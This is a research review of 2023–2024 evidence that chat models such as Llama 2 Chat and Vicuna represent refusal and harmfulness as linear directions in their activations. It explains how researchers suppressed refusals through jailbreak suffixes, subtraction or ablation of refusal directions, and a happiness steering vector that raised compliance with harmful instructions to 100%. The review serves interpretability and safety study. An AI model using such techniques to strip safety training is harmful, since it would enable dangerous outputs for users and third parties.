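# Evidence for linear refusal and harmfulness representations in chat models before the 2024 single-direction paper

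## Refusal in chat models and how a direction is found and tested

A chat model is a language model trained first to predict text, then to follow users' instructions and refuse harmful ones. Refusals usually contain stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". In April 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that refusal depends on one direction in a model's internal activations. Their academic paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, followed in June. Other researchers had been looking for refusal, or for the harmfulness of a prompt, in models' activations since the summer of 2023, using much the same mathematics. How much they had already established depends on the kind of test they ran.

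Chat models can learn to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Meta used this method to train Llama 2 Chat, a family of models that several of these studies used. Annotators wrote prompts that they expected to draw out unsafe behaviour, compared several of the model's responses and chose the safest according to a set of guidelines. Meta trained a separate reward model on those choices, then used its scores to train the chat model further on the annotators' prompts. Nina Panickssery, who published as Nina Rimsky in 2023, quotes Meta's account in her post *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* (2023). The training rewards safe answers but doesn't specify how the network should produce them, so researchers have to investigate how it does.

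Chat models also refuse some requests that aren't dangerous. For example, Panickssery notes that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat declines questions of opinion, such as those about political parties. Harmfulness is a property of an instruction, while refusal is something the model does. The two mostly occur together on plain prompts because models are trained to refuse harmful requests, so a direction extracted from those prompts could represent either one. A jailbreak is an input written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. When a jailbreak succeeds on a harmful request, the instruction is harmful but the model does not refuse.

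### Activations and directions

All of these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a long list of numbers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps that follow. The list is the starting point of the token's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it. Part of that computation happens in attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into a prediction of the next token. A token's activation at a given layer is its list at that layer.

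Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can add a vector to the stream too, and later layers will process it as they would the output of an earlier layer. Many studies work with the activation at the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has processed the whole instruction and is about to produce the first word of its reply.

An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. The working hypothesis in this literature is that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and that how far an activation lies along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. This empirical claim can be wrong or only partly right. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to find the direction that best separated true from false answers, then trained a second classifier whose direction had to be at right angles to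 the first. The second still did better than chance, so they concluded that truth occupies a subspace of more than one dimension in the model they examined.

### Finding a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. It takes two sets of inputs that differ mainly in the concept under study, averages the activations on each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

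Dividing d by its own length gives a vector r of length one, which records only the direction.

The inputs often come as contrast pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote each multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour and once in the letter of the opposite answer. They averaged the differences in activations between the members of each pair, which gives the same vector as subtracting one average from the other. Subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, and averaging over many pairs removes much of the noise in individual pairs. Systematic differences across the dataset remain, so if the harmful instructions are also longer or blunter than the harmless ones, the direction will also reflect length and bluntness.

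In a toy example with two-dimensional activations, the first coordinate represents an instruction's topic and the second represents how harmful it is. Two harmless instructions give activations (3,0) and (5,0), and two harmful ones give (3,2) and (5,6). The means are (4,0) and (4,4), so the difference d is (0,4) and the unit vector r is (0,1). The first coordinate of d is zero because both sets cover the same topics. If the harmful activations had been (4,2) and (6,6) instead, d would have been (1,4), which includes some topic as well as harmfulness.

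Principal component analysis (PCA) can find a similar direction. It finds the axis along which a set of points varies most, called the first principal component. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) apply it mainly to the differences between paired activations and call the result a reading vector. In the toy case, the paired differences are (0,2) and (0,6), which vary only along (0,1), so PCA returns the same direction as the difference in means. Applied to the four raw points, it returns an axis about 11 degrees off, because the topic also contributes some variation. PCA doesn't determine which end of the axis is the harmful one. In their experiments on truthfulness, Zou and colleagues used a few extra examples to determine the sign.

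The two methods agree when the concept is the main thing that varies. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods gave similar vectors, and *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reports that, past a certain layer, the first principal component of harmful and harmless activations coincides with the difference in means. The weights of a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations, also give a direction. Li and colleagues compared these weights with the vector between the means. None of these methods guarantees that the model uses the resulting direction.

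### Testing a direction

The weakest test is reading, which checks whether an activation's projection onto the direction predicts the concept. The researcher computes the projection of an activation x as the dot product r · x (the sum of the products of matching entries). In the toy case, both harmless activations project to 0 and the harmful ones to 2 and 6, so any threshold between 0 and 2 sorts all four correctly. A real study would test the threshold on new prompts, preferably of a different kind from those used to find the direction.

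A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information it can use, but that information may not be about the behaviour being studied. In Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice data, activations always separate by whether the answer letter was A or B, which could be mistaken for separation by behaviour. They checked for separate clustering by behaviour and found that it appeared about a third of the way through the layers. A model may also not use information that a probe can read. Li and colleagues found a 40% gap between the accuracy of probes on the activations of LLaMA 7B, an earlier Meta model, and the accuracy of the model's generated answers. Zou and colleagues therefore treat reading information from activations as evidence of correlation and call for interventions before claiming causation.

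Adding is such an intervention. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple c of the direction to its activations:

x′ = x + c r

With c = 4, the harmless activation (3,0) becomes (3,4), which is as far along the direction as the average harmful activation but has the same topic. If the same addition makes a real model refuse a harmless request, the direction is sufficient to induce refusal, at least at that strength. Researchers call this method activation addition, or steering. Zou and colleagues also use a conditional version, which adds the vector where the activation already points along it and subtracts the vector where the activation points the other way. This version amplifies a weak signal but doesn't change (3,0), which has no component along the direction.

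Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, so they limited the range they used. A large enough multiplier can also move activations outside the range that ordinary prompts produce, where the model's behavior may be weak evidence of how it normally refuses. Adding a random vector of the same length is a sensible control.

Even a clean result from adding a direction doesn't show that the model relies on it when nothing is added, because several mechanisms may each be enough to cause refusal. *Refusal mechanisms* (Arditi and Obeso, 2023) reports an example from activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what it causes. Patching six attention heads from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one could make the model refuse, but disabling the same heads on a harmful prompt did not stop it from refusing.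 Zou and colleagues describe a stricter test of sufficiency than adding the direction. In their recovery experiment, the researcher removes the concept completely, then restores only the identified activity and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

Erasing tests necessity. Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The harmful activation (5,6) has a projection of 6 onto the direction (0,1). Subtracting 6 × (0,1) leaves (5,0), which is identical to one of the harmless activations. If a real model stops refusing when the direction is removed, then refusal in that model depended on the direction, at least on the prompts tested.

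Subtracting a fixed vector looks like the same operation, but it has a different effect, as all four toy activations show.

| Activation | Set | Projection | After adding (0,4) | After subtracting (0,4) | After erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | harmless | 0 | (3,4) | (3,−4) | (3,0) |
| (5,0) | harmless | 0 | (5,4) | (5,−4) | (5,0) |
| (3,2) | harmful | 2 | (3,6) | (3,−2) | (3,0) |
| (5,6) | harmful | 6 | (5,10) | (5,2) | (5,0) |

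Subtracting the direction takes the same amount from every activation. It leaves (5,6) somewhat harmful and pushes (3,2) past zero, into a region where neither set had any points. Erasing, or ablating, the direction removes only each activation's own component along it, so the harmless activations don't change. Arditi wrote in a forum comment that some features, including refusal, seem to be either on or off, and that it makes sense to switch them on by adding the direction but to switch them off by ablating it rather than subtracting it. So if a study finds that subtraction fails to stop refusal, refusal may still depend on the direction.

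After erasure, a damaged model may stop refusing simply because it no longer produces sensible text, so its other abilities need to be checked too. Erasure also does not show how the model computes the direction from a prompt, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. The result does not show what the direction represents either, since erasing a representation of harm might stop refusal just as well as erasing a representation of the decision to refuse.

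The results of all the interventions also depend on how a study measures refusal, and the early studies used different measures. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to one of two fixed answers, and separately had GPT-4 score its free text from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. Arditi and Obeso compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" as the next token. The April 2024 post searched the output for stock phrases of refusal and used a second model to judge whether the text was harmful, since an answer can avoid every stock phrase and still contain nothing dangerous. A shift in the model's choice between given answers is much weaker evidence than a change in the replies it writes itself.

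### Precursors and timeline

Researchers had developed each of these operations for other concepts. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found a direction in word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for single words) that captured gender bias, and used it to reduce that bias. In June 2023, Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads along truthful directions, raising the model Alpaca's truthfulness on a benchmark of common misconceptions from 32.5% to 65.1%. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, which steers a model with vectors computed from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". In the same year, Belrose and colleagues introduced "concept scrubbing", which erases a linearly represented concept at every layer,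 and applied it to parts of speech and gender bias.

The work on refusal and harmfulness in chat models appeared in this order:

- 26 August 2023: Panickssery, *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*, a forum post on a refusal vector in Llama 2 Chat.
- October 2023: Zou and colleagues, a long paper on many concepts, with a section on harmlessness.
- November 2023: Wang and Shu, a paper on steering vectors as an attack on safety-trained models.
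- 8 December 2023: Arditi and Obeso, a forum post on activation patching and refusal in Llama 2 Chat.
- December 2023: Panickssery and colleagues, a paper on steering seven behaviours, refusal among them.
- January 2024: Zheng and colleagues, a paper on system prompts and the representations of harmful and harmless inputs.
- February 2024: Wei and colleagues, a paper on which of a model's weights safety training depends on.
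- 27 April 2024: Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*.
- 30 April 2024: *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a forum post on finding steering vectors without labelled examples.
- June 2024: Arditi and colleagues, the full paper on the single direction.

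## Reading harmfulness from a model's activations

When a jailbreak gets a chat model to answer a harmful request, the model may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so and complied anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases. In October 2023, Zou and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by reading the activations of Vicuna-13B, an open-source chat model.

### The Vicuna experiment

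They took 64 instructions at random from AdvBench, a published list of 520 direct instructions to do something harmful, and 64 benign ones from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They gave each one to the model in the ordinary format for a user's instruction. For concepts such as truthfulness, by contrast, they asked the model outright how much of the concept a text contained.

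They then ran PCA on the differences in activations between paired harmful and harmless instructions. The resulting reading vectors classified held-out instructions with over 90% accuracy. The pairs were random draws from AdvBench and ShareGPT and so were not well matched, which means subtraction would have left many differences unrelated to harmfulness.

They then added two jailbreaks to the instructions. A short handwritten instruction got past Vicuna's refusals about half the time, and a nonsensical suffix of the kind an automated search produces succeeded in the vast majority of cases. Under both jailbreaks, the reading vectors still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions more than 90% of the time. In a separate test with about 250 harmful instructions, the unmodified model refused 99% without an attack, 65% under a manual jailbreak and 16% under an automated one, so the manual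 jailbreak succeeded closer to a third of the time than half.

The main finding is that the jailbreaks lowered Vicuna's refusal rate but not the accuracy of reading harmfulness from its activations. If the jailbreaks had worked by making the model represent harmful instructions as harmless, the harmful activations should have moved to the harmless side and accuracy should have dropped too. Zou and colleagues concluded that Vicuna has a consistent internal concept of harmfulness, and that something other than a failure to detect harm must explain why it complies. This argument by elimination does not identify the other factor.

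In its related-work section, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes the Vicuna directions as "not predictive of model refusal". That is fair for jailbroken prompts, but on plain prompts Vicuna refused 99% of the harmful instructions and followed 94% of the benign ones, so a direction that predicts harm on plain prompts will predict refusal nearly as well.

Classification accuracy is also a coarse measure of how a jailbreak changes the signal. In the toy example from the previous section, the harmful activations project to 2 and 6 and the harmless ones to 0. If a jailbreak cut the harmful projections to 1 and 3, any threshold between 0 and 1 would still classify every prompt correctly, even though the signal had halved. Refusal might well depend on the signal's strength, which is compatible with Zou and colleagues' steering results, where amplifying the signal restored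 many refusals.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (June 2024) gives some evidence that jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal. It compares how far different kinds of jailbreak lowered the harmfulness reading in several chat models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B, another open model. However, the jailbreaks that lowered the reading most, which used distracting material or poems, were not the ones that succeeded most often. So jailbreaks can weaken Vicuna's harmfulness signal without erasing it, but the amount of weakening doesn't explain which jailbreaks work. This conclusion qualifies the one from 2023 and is probably more accurate.

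### Harmful queries and safety prompts

Developers often put a safety prompt in front of a user's query, telling the model to be helpful but to avoid harmful content. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, early 2024) examined why this works. A safety prompt might help the model recognise harmful queries, or it might make the model more likely to refuse queries it already recognises as harmful.

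Their harmful and harmless queries were much better matched than those in the Vicuna set. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative to deceive people and how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. They dropped pairs if GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, checked the rest by hand, and sampled 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries of similar length, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens respectively.

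They ran these queries through eight chat models of 7 billion parameters each, including Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna and two versions of Mistral-Instruct. For each query, they took the top layer's activation at the last input token and projected it onto the first two principal components. When the models had no safety prompt, a straight boundary fitted by logistic regression largely separated harmful from harmless queries. The third to sixth principal components did not separate them well. Adding one of three safety prompts did not noticeably improve the separation, so they rejected the idea that safety prompts work by helping models recognise harm. They judged the separation from plots of the same 200 queries used to fit the boundary, which is weaker evidence than a high score on new prompts.

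The models nevertheless behaved very differently. Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each query. With no safety prompt and no jailbreak, Llama 2 Chat complied in none of its 2,000 replies to harmful queries, while Mistral-Instruct v0.1 complied in 1,047. Both models' activations separated the harmful queries from the harmless ones, so separability alone can't account for refusal. This is a different kind of evidence for Zou and colleagues' conclusion, because Mistral complied with harmful queries that nobody had disguised.

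The safety prompts did shift the activations of all the queries, both harmful and harmless. Zheng and colleagues fitted a second boundary, between queries that a model tended to refuse and queries that it tended to answer, and took the direction perpendicular to it as the direction of increasing refusal. The three safety prompts moved activations in similar ways, usually partly along this refusal direction. False refusals rose accordingly. Llama 2 Chat refused 4% of the harmless queries at least once in 20 attempts without a safety prompt, and 21% with Meta's own safety prompt.

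They then tested the distinction by replacing the words of a safety prompt with vectors and training only those vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They optimised the vectors to move harmful queries along the refusal direction and harmless queries against it, while keeping the two kinds of query distinguishable by harmfulness. Another term in the training objective limited unrelated changes to the activations. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful instructions, averaged over all eight.

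| Safety prompt | Compliance on AdvBench | Compliance on MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.9% |
| Meta's original wording | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| Optimised for both aims | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Optimised without the refusal aim | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Optimised without the harmfulness aim | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Changing the prompt to make harmful queries easier to distinguish barely improved on its original wording, whereas changing it to move queries along the refusal direction removed most of the remaining compliance. Neither test set closely resembles the "How to" questions. AdvBench consists of commands, and MaliciousInstruct contains 100 harmful questions covering ten kinds of malicious intent. The difference between the two prompt changes is the paper's best evidence that recognising harm and tending to refuse are distinct, because it rests on changes in the models' replies. The evidence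 about activations is still indirect, because Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt rather than editing the activations themselves. They also estimated both directions within the same four principal components, so the two may not be independent.

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, also from January 2024, Wolf, Wies and colleagues studied how adding steering vectors affects alignment and helpfulness. They found, in theory and in experiments, that alignment rises roughly linearly with the length of the added vector while helpfulness falls roughly with the square of that length, so small additions lose the least helpfulness for each gain in alignment. Their proof assumes that a linear boundary separates the representations of aligned and misaligned answers. They support this assumption with some evidence, but because it concerns answers,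 it doesn't bear on whether harmfulness can be read from a prompt.

### What a harmfulness probe may be reading

AdvBench and ShareGPT differ in source and style as well as harmfulness. AdvBench instructions are short, blunt commands from a single research project, while ShareGPT consists of whatever real users typed into a chatbot. The Vicuna direction may therefore partly reflect these other differences, and testing it on held-out instructions from the same two sources can't rule that out.

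Such differences can be trivial. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, notes that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop, while prompts in Alpaca, a common source of harmless instructions, typically don't. Checking for the full stop is nearly enough to tell the two datasets apart. Zheng and colleagues had a milder form of the problem when they replaced their harmful questions with AdvBench commands but kept the harmless questions. The optimised safety prompt was just as effective against harmful queries, but the models' score for general answer quality fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. Zheng and colleagues thought this was probably because the format of the prompts had become a distraction.

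The same doubt applies to the jailbreak result. Appending a suffix to an AdvBench command does not change the command's own wording. If the Vicuna direction partly reflected AdvBench's style, it could keep classifying correctly under attack for that reason, and its stability would then be little evidence that it represents harm. Elsewhere in their paper, Zou and colleagues describe a similar weakness in an immorality detector they ran on another Vicuna model. The detector responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless output, and they suggest that it may not reliably track intent.

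Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) later tested the problem directly in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, each time with one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets but fell sharply on new ones. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.5% on its own two datasets but identified only 41.7% of AdvBench prompts as harmful, and 29.0% of those in HarmBench, a more recent collection of harmful requests.

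The worst failures seem to come from differences in prompt format. A probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 1.2% of AdvBench prompts as harmful. Its harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions and its harmless ones were Alpaca instructions, so it may have learned to classify questions as harmful and commands as safe.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, such as changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probe classified 96.0% as harmless. Vocabulary also affected the probes, which flagged between 40% and 80% of safe prompts containing alarming words. On the original datasets, a classifier that only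 counted words and short phrases usually reached 95% accuracy without using any activations.

These results cast doubt on probes trained on one harmful source and one harmless source, as Zou and colleagues' was, but they don't prove that models lack a general representation of harmfulness. A classifier will use whatever separates its training data most easily, which in these datasets is often style.

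Llorente-Saguer obtained much better transfer in 12 small models, from 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, after fitting a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts with the final punctuation removed. The test prompts included three sources not used for fitting: HarmBench, JailbreakBench (another set of harmful requests) and the safe half of XSTest, whose prompts sound harmful but aren't. The mean AUC across the models was 0.982. AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the direction caught 79.7% of the harmful ones on average.

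The two studies conflict less than they seem to. AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so it can be high on new data even when the threshold from the training data is in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on that threshold. Llorente-Saguer's average also includes further prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, the easy part of the test, and the harmful sources may be closer to each other in form than those Wang and colleagues used. Even so, a direction that only detected AdvBench's style would be unlikely to do this well.

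*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much a probe detects beyond a prompt's wording. The probes were trained on XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share alarming vocabulary (one asks how to kill a Python process, another how to kill a person), and tested on types of prompt they had not seen. They beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On a second set of 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm. Overall, the evidence so far seems to show a signal beyond vocabulary, but its size varies a lot between models and test sets, and nobody has measured it for the Vicuna vectors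 of 2023.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even a direction that does represent harmfulness may play no part in refusal. Tsatsos fitted the probes to base models, which have not yet gone through chat or safety training. Llorente-Saguer found that harmfulness was about equally readable in base models and the chat versions from the same families, and just as readable in versions from which other people had removed the ability to refuse. A base model has no trained habit of refusing, so it presumably distinguishes harmful text because doing so helps with prediction. Safety training may then connect refusal to that existing representation, but a probe on the finished chat model can't show that it did.

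A model may also compute harmfulness more clearly when prompted to judge it. When Wang and colleagues asked their models whether prompts were harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct on every dataset they tried, including AdvBench and HarmBench, on which the probes had failed. The models could evidently judge harm, but the probes had not detected that judgement from activations on the bare prompts.

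David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found a related effect in probes for harmful requests and other attacks. They trained the probes on all but one of their datasets and tested them on the one left out. Fomin had earlier found that AUC was 8 to 16 points lower in such tests than on familiar data. Adding a short instruction to classify the input, and reading the activation after it, raised AUC by up to about 4 points. The gain was about the same when the instruction used the meaningless labels "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. Vicuna's prompts contained no such instruction, so the results from Vicuna are more relevant to the model's ordinary behaviour, but they may also depend more on surface features.

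The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts isn't unique either. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer extracted one direction from the activation at the last token and another from the maximum of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, even though they came from the same prompts and layer. Each still separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to activations extracted the other way, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. We can't tell from classification scores this close which direction affects refusal, if either does.

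## Adding and subtracting refusal vectors

If a direction merely correlates with refusal, adding it to a model's activations should affect refusals no more than adding a random vector of the same length. Between August and December 2023, two research groups added and subtracted directions for refusal and harmfulness in Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. Both groups changed the models' behavior, but the changes didn't always appear in freely generated text.

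### A refusal vector in Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery published the earliest of these experiments on the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* index dates the post to 26 August 2023. In two posts over the previous month, she had steered sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes. She then applied the same technique to refusal.

She wanted to test safety training without having to find the right jailbreak. She reasoned that if subtracting a refusal vector easily made a model produce unacceptable text, some prompt could probably do the same. A model that withstood small changes to its activations would offer a stronger guarantee of safety. One reader asked how to calibrate such a test, since it was unclear how much adversarial prompting a vector of a given length corresponds to. All the steering results of 2023 have a similar problem. Researchers choose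 the length of the vector they add, so if refusal doesn't change, the vector may only have been too short.

Claude 2 and GPT-4 generated the questions, each with a declining and a complying answer. Some questions were about ordinary rule-breaking, such as cheating in a school exam, and many others were about controversial topics or opinions. A script turned each question into a choice between A and B, and Panickssery computed the vector from the difference in activations between the declining and complying choices.

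Because both answers follow the same question, the question's harmfulness largely cancels out. But the complying answer often contains unacceptable advice, so the vector may partly represent the content of the answer as well as refusal.

Panickssery plotted the activations at each layer using t-SNE, a method that maps points to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. The activations for refusals and compliant answers formed separate clusters from about layer 10 of the model's 32. The clusters in her sycophancy data had appeared at about layer 14, and she suggested that refusal might be a simpler or shallower concept. The datasets could also explain the difference, because refusals use much the same words while sycophantic answers vary with the user's opinion.

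T-SNE can separate groups that no straight boundary could, so these plots don't establish that the model represents refusal linearly. Panickssery and colleagues provided better evidence in the December paper by projecting refusal data from the same model onto two principal components, which is a linear operation. The clusters were not visible at layer 9 but appeared at layer 10.

She then subtracted the vector while the model answered questions that it would normally decline. The effect was most noticeable at layers 10 to 20, a range that starts at about the layer where the clusters appeared. Most of the sample replies in the post are about the model itself or its opinions, such as what it thinks of a political party. Llama 2 Chat tends to answer such questions by saying that it is an AI and has no preferences, but with the vector subtracted it claimed to love eating cereal and to feel sad.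 At some layers it also described stereotypes about Italians and women, which it usually refuses to do.

These samples are the only evidence in the post that subtraction works. Panickssery didn't report a refusal rate, a comparison with a random vector or a measure of text quality, and some of the samples are damaged. In one reply, the model repeated that it was "just an AI" while claiming to have many opinions about the Democratic Party. In an April 2024 forum comment, she called the method an early variant that "reduces coherence too much to be useful". Damage alone is unlikely to explain the results, though, because most of the steered replies still answer the question. The post gives some evidence that the vector affects whether this model disclaims opinions, but very little evidence about its effect on responses to dangerous requests.

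Panickssery also measured how closely the activation at each token of a reply aligned with the vector. Phrases such as "I apologize" had a positive dot product with it, while phrases that began to supply the requested content had a negative one. The same pattern appears in the December paper, in a reply to a request for help with hacking a friend's account. The model's refusals scored positive and its mentions of the hacking scored negative. The vector seems to track refusing language as the model produces it, because if it represented the harmfulness of the topic, the mentions of hacking should also have scored positive.

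### Steering Vicuna with a harmfulness vector

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues derived a direction from instructions rather than answers. Their reading vectors still classified prompts to Vicuna-13B correctly when a jailbreak had made the model comply, so they asked whether strengthening this harmfulness signal would make the model refuse again.

Adding the vector to every activation could make harmless instructions look harmful too. Zou and colleagues therefore compared simple addition with their conditional version, which they call a piece-wise operator:

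x′ = x + c · sign(r · x) r

Here sign(r · x) is +1 for a positive projection and −1 for a negative one. For example, suppose a jailbreak has weakened a harmful instruction's projection to 0.5, and a harmless instruction projects to −1. Simple addition with c = 2 moves them to 2.5 and 1, so both now look harmful. The piece-wise operator moves them to 2.5 and −3, which widens the gap.

The operator works only if the model has already classified the instruction correctly. If the jailbreak had pushed the harmful instruction to −0.5, the operator would move it to −2.5 and make it look safer, while simple addition would move it to 1.5. The operator also requires zero to fall between the harmful and harmless activations, which raw activations don't guarantee.

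Zou and colleagues tested both methods on 500 new instructions, half harmful and half harmless. They ran each test with the plain prompt, with a short handwritten jailbreak and with an automatically generated suffix. The table gives the percentage of harmless instructions Vicuna followed, then the percentage of harmful ones it refused.

| Method | Plain prompt | Handwritten jailbreak | Automated suffix |
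|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
| Simple addition | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
| Piece-wise operator | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

The effect was largest under the automated suffix, where refusal of harmful instructions rose from 16% to 81% with simple addition and to 83% with the piece-wise operator. Compliance with benign instructions fell only from 98% to 92%. This difference suggests that the vector did not just make Vicuna refuse more of everything, which would have affected harmful and benign instructions more equally. The results also suggest that the suffix leaves the model close enough to refusing that a stronger harmfulness signal often restores refusal.

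Steering did not help on plain prompts. Vicuna already refused 99% of the harmful instructions, and simple addition cut its compliance with benign ones from 94% to 86%, or about 20 more refusals among 250 instructions. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* cites this increase of eight percentage points as earlier evidence that adding a direction can induce refusal. The evidence is modest, because at that strength Vicuna still followed most harmless instructions, and adding the vector mainly changed its responses to harmful ones.

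The piece-wise operator's advantage over simple addition is also modest. It helped most under the handwritten jailbreak, where it raised refusal of harmful instructions by a further six percentage points, or about 15 instructions. Under the automated suffix, the difference was two points, and compliance with benign instructions was identical. Zou and colleagues say simple addition has a sharper trade-off between refusing harmful requests and following benign ones. The figures support this, but some of the gaps are only about five instructions.

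The comparison doesn't include a random vector. In a separate experiment on memorised quotations, Zou and colleagues made one by shuffling the entries of their reading vector. It barely changed how often the model reproduced the quotations, whereas subtracting the real vector cut the rate by roughly half or more. A similar control for harmfulness would have shown how much of the extra refusal on benign prompts came from a general disturbance to the model. Such a disturbance is less likely to explain why refusals to harmful instructions were restored so selectively.

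#### Suppressing refusal by addition

These tests all increased refusal. Zou later cited a demonstration notebook in the paper's code repository as evidence that the method can also reduce it. He said the notebook adds a "harmlessness" direction, the same kind of vector with its sign reversed, and Llama 2 then answers a request it would otherwise refuse. In an April 2024 argument over credit, Arditi replied that the notebook covers one prompt on one model. His group had tried subtracting their refusal direction at particular layers but couldn't consistently suppress refusal while keeping the text coherent.

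The October paper reports one much larger reduction in refusal, from a different vector. Zou and colleagues extracted directions for six emotions from Llama 2 13B Chat, using short scenarios that GPT-4 wrote to evoke each emotion. They then added some of these directions while the model responded to 500 harmful instructions. Adding the happiness direction raised compliance from 0% to 100%, while adding the sadness direction left it at 0%.

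Even a complete change in refusal after adding a vector doesn't show that the vector represents refusal. Happiness isn't the concept of refusal or harmlessness, yet adding it removed every refusal that Zou and colleagues counted. The happiness vector may overlap with whatever direction the model uses to refuse, or an elated tone may make the usual opening of a refusal unlikely. The sadness result shows that not every emotion has this effect. Zou and colleagues tabulated only the compliance rate, which doesn't measure how coherent the replies were or how much harmful content they contained.

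### Contrastive Activation Addition

Panickssery returned to refusal in a December 2023 paper with five co-authors. The paper named the method from her earlier posts Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) and tested it much more thoroughly. A forum post about the paper followed on 2 January 2024, according to LessWrong, and the paper was published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in August 2024.

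CAA computes its vector for a given layer as

v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

where N is the number of questions, p is a question with its two possible answers, c₊ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, c₋ is the other letter, and a gives the activation at that letter.

The letter is a useful place to read the activation because the text before it is identical in both versions. To check that the activation carried more than the symbol itself, Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue writing after each letter. The model typically justified the answer that letter selected, even when it would normally have disagreed.

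They then added multiples of the vector at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours:

- coordinating with other AIs
- corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction
- hallucination
- preferring immediate rewards
- survival instinct
- sycophancy
- refusal

The researchers built the refusal vector from 408 questions, generated with GPT-4's help, that each contrasted a refusal with a direct answer to something the model isn't supposed to answer directly. They scaled the vectors for all behaviours to the same length, so a multiplier of 1 means the same size of change for each. They tested every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1, and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They measured these effects on the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour that they used for the main results. This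 may inflate the main results, but probably only slightly, because nearby layers also worked well and they used one layer for all the behaviours.

#### Choosing between given answers

On the multiple-choice questions, adding the refusal vector raised the probability of the refusing answer in both models, and subtracting it lowered that probability. The table also includes GPT-4's ratings of how much the 7B model refused in its free-text answers. All rows use layer 13 and multipliers of −1, 0 and 1.

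| Test | Subtracting | No steering | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, probability of the refusing answer | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 7B, probability of the refusing answer | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 7B, rating of free text | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| 7B fine-tuned to refuse, rating of free text | 5.42 | 5.34 | 4.42 |
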